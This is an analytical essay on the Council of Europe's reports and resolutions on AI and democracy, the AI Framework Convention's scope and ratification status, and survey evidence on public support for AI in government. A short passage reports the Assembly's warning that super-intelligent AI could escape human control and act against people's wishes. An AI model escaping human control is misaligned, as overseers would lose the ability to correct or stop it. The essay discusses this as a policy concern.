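A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on safeguards in military uses of its models. That is a suspicion, and the government cited security. Still, a state that can withdraw a model for safety can use the same power against a company that refuses to help with surveillance.

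The Assembly demands "democratic oversight" of large companies but never defines it, so the resolution offers no clear test for a case like this. The transparency and accountability that Bergamini wants in automated decisions would be a reasonable place to start, and the American arrangement does badly on both. The Assembly also worries about dependence on a few private companies, but Europeans who relied on Fable 5 turned out to depend on a foreign government they had no part in electing, too.

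### Decisions by machines

Bergamini begins her argument about automated politics with a 2019 survey in which, she writes, a quarter of people would prefer AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians". The source is *European Tech Insights 2019*, for which IE University in Spain surveyed 2,576 adults through a paid online panel. The researchers asked people how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country", and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. The question did not mention politicians, so someone could have been in favour because they welcomed AI in managing hospitals or power grids, while still wanting a parliament.

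The comparison with politicians came from the researchers' summary of the results, which mentions people who would "rather have an AI make policy decisions than politicians". IE University repeated it in its publicity, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and so did the press. Bergamini's sentence is almost identical to the opening of Bischof's news story, *A surprising number of people trust AI to make better policy decisions*. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands.

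Later rounds used different questions, so they do not show a trend. In 2021 the researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. According to NBC Washington, 51% of Europeans and 75% of people in China were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Majorities in the UK, the Netherlands and Germany were also opposed, according to Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). Some of the support may have come from people who just wanted fewer politicians. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI, and 81% would not trust AI with their personal finances. Neither question is about government, but the answers make it hard to believe that people generally want machines to govern them.

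Bergamini's argument against such rule does not depend on how many people want it. It has four steps:

1. Political choices rest on interests and values. They can be valid without being absolute or "scientific", and voters should ask about the reasons behind them.
2. Algorithms work from statistical correlations and do not understand what causes what.
3. People often cannot reconstruct how an algorithm reached a decision, and they tend to accept its output anyway, a habit known as automation bias. Nobody is then accountable.
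4. Political goals must therefore stay with humans who have democratic legitimacy and bear political and legal responsibility.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. If two groups want different things from a budget, even a machine with perfect knowledge of causes could only predict what each option would bring about, not settle whose interests should come first. The point about correlation is much weaker, because human officials also act on correlations and a machine that understood causes would still have no mandate. Including that point also weakens the argument unnecessarily, since better technology might let machines understand causes.

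Bergamini's conclusion covers only political goals, so it leaves room for AI to work out the means. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Whoever sets up a system to detect benefit fraud, for example, has to balance missed cases against false accusations, and that is a political choice, perhaps made without noticing. Bergamini comes close to this point in her conclusions, where she warns that ordinary statistical errors can turn into systematic repression of particular groups once they enter political decisions.

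A critic could reply that governments already depend on experts whose work almost nobody can follow. A finance minister cannot reconstruct the central bank's forecasts, and few voters could check them. If governments shouldn't use algorithms because they are opaque, it seems they shouldn't rely on economists or epidemiologists either.

Bergamini does not address this objection, but her memorandum contains the material for an answer. Parliament can summon an economist, ask for reasons, hear a rival and dismiss the minister who took the advice. On this view, opacity is a problem mainly because it makes it harder to hold somebody accountable for a decision. A minister may therefore use an algorithm as an adviser, provided the minister can refuse its advice and takes the blame if it is wrong. Bergamini also complains that decision-making has become less political in recent decades, and that it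 is unjust to get people used to accepting choices on authority. She could therefore accept the comparison with experts and say that too much deference to them is also a fault.

This answer works only if the minister really makes the decision. A minister who approves every recommendation unread is only formally responsible, so whether the answer holds depends largely on how strong automation bias is among officials. Bergamini asserts that this bias undermines accountability but offers no measurements.

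### Trust and the possible benefits

Bergamini attributes the appeal of rule by machines to distrust of politicians. She took this explanation almost word for word from IE University, whose researchers wrote that the attitude "probably" relates to growing mistrust. The explanation is plausible, but their survey is not evidence for it. They published no question about trust in politicians, so they could not check whether the people who distrusted politicians were the ones who favoured AI.

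Bergamini thinks AI can strengthen or weaken trust. Democratic institutions need citizens' confidence, and she lists its loss among the signs of a crisis that technology may "both help resolve and aggravate". If people turn to algorithms because they distrust politicians, and then find that nobody can explain or correct an algorithm's decision, their distrust will probably deepen. But AI could make public institutions easier to inspect, and so help people trust the state and each other.

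In its resolution on Bergamini's report, the Assembly asks for a treaty that maximises AI's benefits as well as limiting its harm. It hopes that AI will help governments fight corruption and economic crime, make their work more transparent, and respond better to what citizens need. It also hopes AI will make it easier for people to find political information, take part from a distance and send politicians their views. Some of these benefits come from the same abilities that worry Bergamini elsewhere. Software that collects citizens' views for a ministry can also help a campaign adjust its message to the public mood. The Assembly wants AI to make democracy "more direct", but Bergamini warns that it could be used to abuse direct democracy. For the Council of Europe's own work, she suggests citizens' assemblies and "electronic agoras", which are online forums for public deliberation, but she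 names no country or project that had tried using AI in them.

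## What rules did the report ask for, and what became of them?

In Recommendation 2181, the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to support a legally binding instrument on AI, "possibly in the form of a convention". It wanted the instrument to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, apply to everyone involved and include mechanisms to make sure states carried it out. In the accompanying resolution, it added that instruments for particular sectors could complement this one where necessary.

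### Five principles

The Assembly wanted the treaty to implement five ethical principles. Bergamini's appendix defines them as follows:

- **Transparency:** people can understand how a system works and how it produces its results.
- **Justice and fairness:** the system is impartial, consistent and non-discriminatory, and anyone it affects can challenge the result and obtain a remedy.
- **Responsibility:** a human being is responsible, and legally liable, for any decision affecting individual rights and freedoms.
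- **Safety and security:** the system is robust, resists outside interference and does not perform unintended actions.
- **Privacy:** the system complies with the EU's data protection regulation and the Council of Europe's own data protection convention, where they apply.

The report asks developers to build these principles in from the start and assess the effect on human rights, because adding safeguards to a finished product is not enough. It calls for stricter safeguards as the possible harm grows. Voluntary internal charters may be enough for the least sensitive uses, but the most sensitive need binding law, and all uses need some independent oversight.

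Without this sliding scale, the transparency principle would be very hard to satisfy because, according to the same appendix, people may be unable to understand some machine learning systems. People need to know why a border agency turned them away, but few need to know why Netflix suggested a film. However, the scale depends on a system's "intended and foreseeable uses", which are easy to list for software that checks passports but much harder for a chatbot.

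Democracy is not one of the five principles. It appears in the appendix only as a wider concern, where it refers to public involvement in writing the rules. The Assembly's resolution made up for this by asking for separate provisions against election interference, misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies.

### The case against self-regulation

Bergamini says companies' ethics codes give developers and critics a common language, raise awareness of risks and set a standard for judging a company later, but she objects that they create no accountability. She cites a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute at New York University, which argued that companies selling software to grade students or assess immigrants are accountable to little more than their own ethical statements.

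She does not spell out her reasoning, but it seems to be roughly that an accountable company has to answer to an outsider who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. On this view, a code that a company writes for itself creates no accountability, however good its content, because the company can reinterpret or drop it and no outsider can enforce it.

Her main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for the company's work on AI in 2018. In 2019 Google launched an independent ethics board and closed it less than two weeks later, after controversy over its members. The closure shows how easily a company can abolish its own ethics board. It also shows that outside criticism had some effect without any law, although the critics could not make Google appoint a better board. Bergamini mentions that Microsoft, Facebook and Axon, which makes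 police body cameras, also had ethics boards or advisers, but she does not examine whether any of these boards or advisers ever stopped a product.

Pichai had also called for regulation, so the disagreement was partly about its form. He wanted tailored rules for areas such as self-driving cars and health technology, while the Assembly wanted a general treaty, supplemented by rules for particular sectors. One argument for a general treaty, which Bergamini does not make, is that damage to democracy falls outside any single sector.

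### Oversight before the harm

Bergamini expects that without independent oversight, large companies would carry on as before and most states would ignore violations, seeing them as acceptable when "pursuing a vital interest". She also thinks a regulator that only punishes companies afterwards would fail, because large companies can usually afford a fine "no matter the amount" and the damage is often impossible to undo once a technology is in use. She therefore wants ex ante oversight, in which a body with technical, legal and ethical expertise checks systems before they cause harm.

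The point about fines is weak. Lawmakers can set fines as a share of a company's turnover, high enough that no company can ignore them. The prospect of a fine can also prevent harm. The point about irreversible damage is much stronger. A court can compensate someone who lost a job because of a faulty algorithm, but it can't do much for voters after a manipulated election. Romania reran its presidential election, but that took months and could not bring back the original contest.

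Checking systems in advance is difficult too, because overseers must predict the effects of a product that few people have used. Medicine regulators rely on trials, but a medicine has a defined purpose, and its effects are easier to measure than an influence on public debate. Bergamini also says it "goes without saying" that the oversight body should involve all relevant stakeholders. Elsewhere she counts private companies as stakeholders, which is hard to reconcile with the body's independence unless they only give advice.

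There is a further problem. If most states would rather look away, why would they create a body that stops them from doing so?

One answer is that governments sometimes jointly accept rules that they would not adopt alone. A government may tolerate a company's abuses for fear that the company will invest elsewhere, and a treaty that also binds its neighbours reduces that fear. Council of Europe members have already accepted this kind of constraint from the European Court of Human Rights, which regularly rules against them. But this does not explain why a government would restrict surveillance that it wants for itself. One would therefore expect states to agree on respectable principles, exempt national security and supervise compliance themselves, and the treaty they negotiated comes fairly close to that.

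### From the recommendation to the treaty

The Committee of Ministers replied to Recommendation 2181 on 7 July 2021. It agreed that regulating AI was a major concern and pointed to a decision the ministers had taken in Hamburg on 21 May. They had given priority to a legal framework for AI and told their deputies to focus on a binding general instrument, with further instruments for specific sectors. They wanted negotiations to begin by May 2022.

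The Assembly had asked for this structure. But the ministers did not say whether the treaty would apply to all stakeholders or how anyone would enforce it. They also wanted the framework to be "conducive to innovation", a condition not in the Assembly's recommendation.

The Committee of Ministers was already moving towards a treaty before the Assembly voted on Bergamini's report, so the report should not be credited with the treaty, though it may have added political support. The ministers had set up CAHAI more than a year before the vote, and they noted CAHAI's feasibility study in their decision. The Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report to the Assembly, that CAHAI adopted the study on 17 December 2020 and a paper on the possible elements of a treaty a year later.

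A successor committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states took part (the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022), as did the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries. The Council of Europe also counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as participants. But Ævarsdóttir, who attended for the Assembly, says that only potential parties to the treaty could join the drafting group, and that this group settled some compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, too late for anyone else to analyse or debate them properly.

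### How the treaty compares

The Assembly's principles largely made it into the Framework Convention. The convention has seven principles, including transparency, equality, accountability, privacy and reliability, which apply throughout the life cycle of AI systems. In April 2024 the Assembly's legal affairs committee was satisfied that the draft reflected most of the 2020 principles, though it would have preferred some, such as privacy, to be individual rights. It objected more strongly to the treaty's scope in a draft opinion that it adopted unanimously.

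The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway and Ukraine have made opposite choices, according to the declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database.

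The legal affairs committee called this "a significant loophole", because private companies develop and run many AI systems. It affects Bergamini's main concern, democratic oversight of large companies. The negotiators explained that addressing a risk means taking real measures, and that they expected states' approaches to the private sector to develop over time. The committee accepted that the negotiators had to accommodate very different legal and political traditions. The Assembly had wanted a treaty that was both global and binding on companies, and these aims turned out to conflict. The United States signed the treaty, but it might not have done so if the text had imposed strict duties on American companies.

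States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The negotiators specified that the treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. This matters for Bergamini's fears about facial recognition at demonstrations, but a government could avoid the treaty's rules by treating a protest movement as a security threat. The committee proposed deleting the defence exemption and letting states restrict the treaty only where "necessary" for security or defence. Governments would then have had to justify each restriction, but the negotiators kept the exemptions for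 both national security and defence.

Article 5 of the treaty requires states to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. This is the part of the treaty closest to Bergamini's subject, and it is broad enough to cover most of the dangers she describes. But it requires states only to try, and has no specific rule on micro-targeting, misinformation or recommendation algorithms.

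The negotiators acknowledged that "democratic institutions and processes" had no agreed definition. They gave free and fair elections as an example in their explanatory report, but the legal affairs committee could not get that example into the article itself. The committee also regretted that the treaty contained so little on how AI might help democracy, which the Assembly had also asked for in 2020.

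**Oversight.** Each state must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the actual and potential risks of AI systems, and consider whether some uses require a ban or moratorium. This is in the spirit of ex ante review, done before harm occurs. Each state must also have its own independent body to monitor compliance, with the necessary powers and expertise. The committee wanted the treaty to list those powers, including powers to investigate and act on complaints.

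At the international level, the states supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or stop a company from releasing a product. Bergamini had asked for an independent mechanism instead, because she expected states to overlook problems.

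### Still waiting for ratifications

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026), the EU was still the only party. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, the treaty still needed all three member-state ratifications.

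By June 2026, the UK, France and Norway had not ratified the treaty, and France had not signed it separately from the EU. Some websites nevertheless say that the treaty is already in force. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that it would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including those three.

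Ratification by the EU alone has a limited effect because the EU already has its own binding AI law. The treaty would make more difference in the member states outside the EU. Fourteen of those states had signed it by mid-June 2026, along with Albania, but signing alone does not bind them to its terms.

### The second report

Bergamini presented her second report on AI and democracy (Doc. 16417) on 2 June 2026. On 24 June, the Assembly adopted Resolution 2662, based on that report, by 91 votes to 3 with 2 abstentions. Her committee had heard six outside speakers in 2025, four of whom worked for AI or data companies (two for OpenAI, one for Mistral AI and one for Palantir).

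In her memorandum, Bergamini calls the Framework Convention a pioneering treaty but says it is "not enough". The Assembly urges states to ratify it and to consider the need to regulate all new AI technologies, including those for security and defence, a question the negotiators had left out. It again calls for risk assessment throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and it puts more emphasis than in 2020 on holding developers and platforms accountable for harm and giving victims redress.

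The biggest change is the second report's attention to "super" AI, its name for artificial super-intelligence. Bergamini's 2020 report had only one sentence on the fear of AI taking over. Now the Assembly warns that super AI could develop its own consciousness and escape human control, "with disastrous consequences". Unfortunately, the resolution puts these two possibilities together, though a system would not need to be conscious to act against people's wishes.

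The Assembly asks states to "consider" defining red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on developing super AI. In the memorandum, Bergamini reports two public appeals for such limits. The AI Red Lines Initiative called on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can be safe. She mentions nuclear treaties as a possible model, but she does not recommend a moratorium in her own conclusions. Neither she nor the Assembly explains how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project. A moratorium would be the strictest form of the ex ante control she wanted in 2020, and it would need a precise threshold.

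The Assembly also wants all states to consider creating a world body dedicated to overseeing AI. It could set common standards and coordinate the work of existing organisations. The resolution gives it no power to inspect or punish, so it would be much weaker than the overseer Bergamini described in 2020.

The resolution's support for European industry is also new. The Assembly wants money for data centres, computing power and chip production, and it wants simpler regulation in promising fields and "greater tolerance of controlled risk-taking". Bergamini argues that regulation and innovation are compatible, and blames Europe's lag on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and aversion to risk. She may be right, but the tone is less cautious than in 2020, when the appendix appealed to the precautionary principle.

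Part of the motive is concern about dependence on foreign technology. Bergamini warns that countries that control AI infrastructure will be able to "shut down" services that other countries use, as a tool of foreign policy. When the Assembly voted, it added a paragraph to the committee's draft calling for concrete steps against dependence on foreign or private providers. The Anthropic models that the US government had forced off the market earlier that month were still unavailable at the time. The resolution does not mention the case, so the timing may be a coincidence.

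The Assembly made two other additions. It asked states to leave no gap between the rules for AI and those for online platforms, now that chatbots are part of social media and search engines, and it asked signatories of the Framework Convention to coordinate how they implement it. It also called on companies to cooperate in good faith with international organisations. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but such an agreement does not replace oversight.

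### Is current AI "narrow"?

In 2026, Bergamini describes current AI as "narrow", as the appendix did in 2020. She uses "general" AI only for future systems that can apply what they have learned to different contexts and match human abilities.

This was a reasonable description of most systems in 2020, but it does not fit the chatbots she discusses at length in the second report. A single language model can explain a policy, write a student's essay, give voting advice and argue for a candidate. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, models argued about hundreds of political issues.

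Her example of Anthropic's Mythos is also misleading. She notes that it seems to outperform humans at finding vulnerabilities, but she calls it a "cyber security model" when it is not a specialised tool. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November versions of Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

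Bergamini requires general AI to match human abilities, so she has a reason to exclude a very versatile model that still does some things worse than people. Her scheme, however, has no category for such a model. The EU's AI Act sets separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models, but Bergamini leaves these out and summarises the law as four levels of risk.

The omission matters because rules that depend on a system's intended use work badly for a model that people can use for almost anything. Also, if general AI is still only a possibility, super AI looks at least two steps away, so governments have little reason to start work on the moratorium that the Assembly has asked them to consider.
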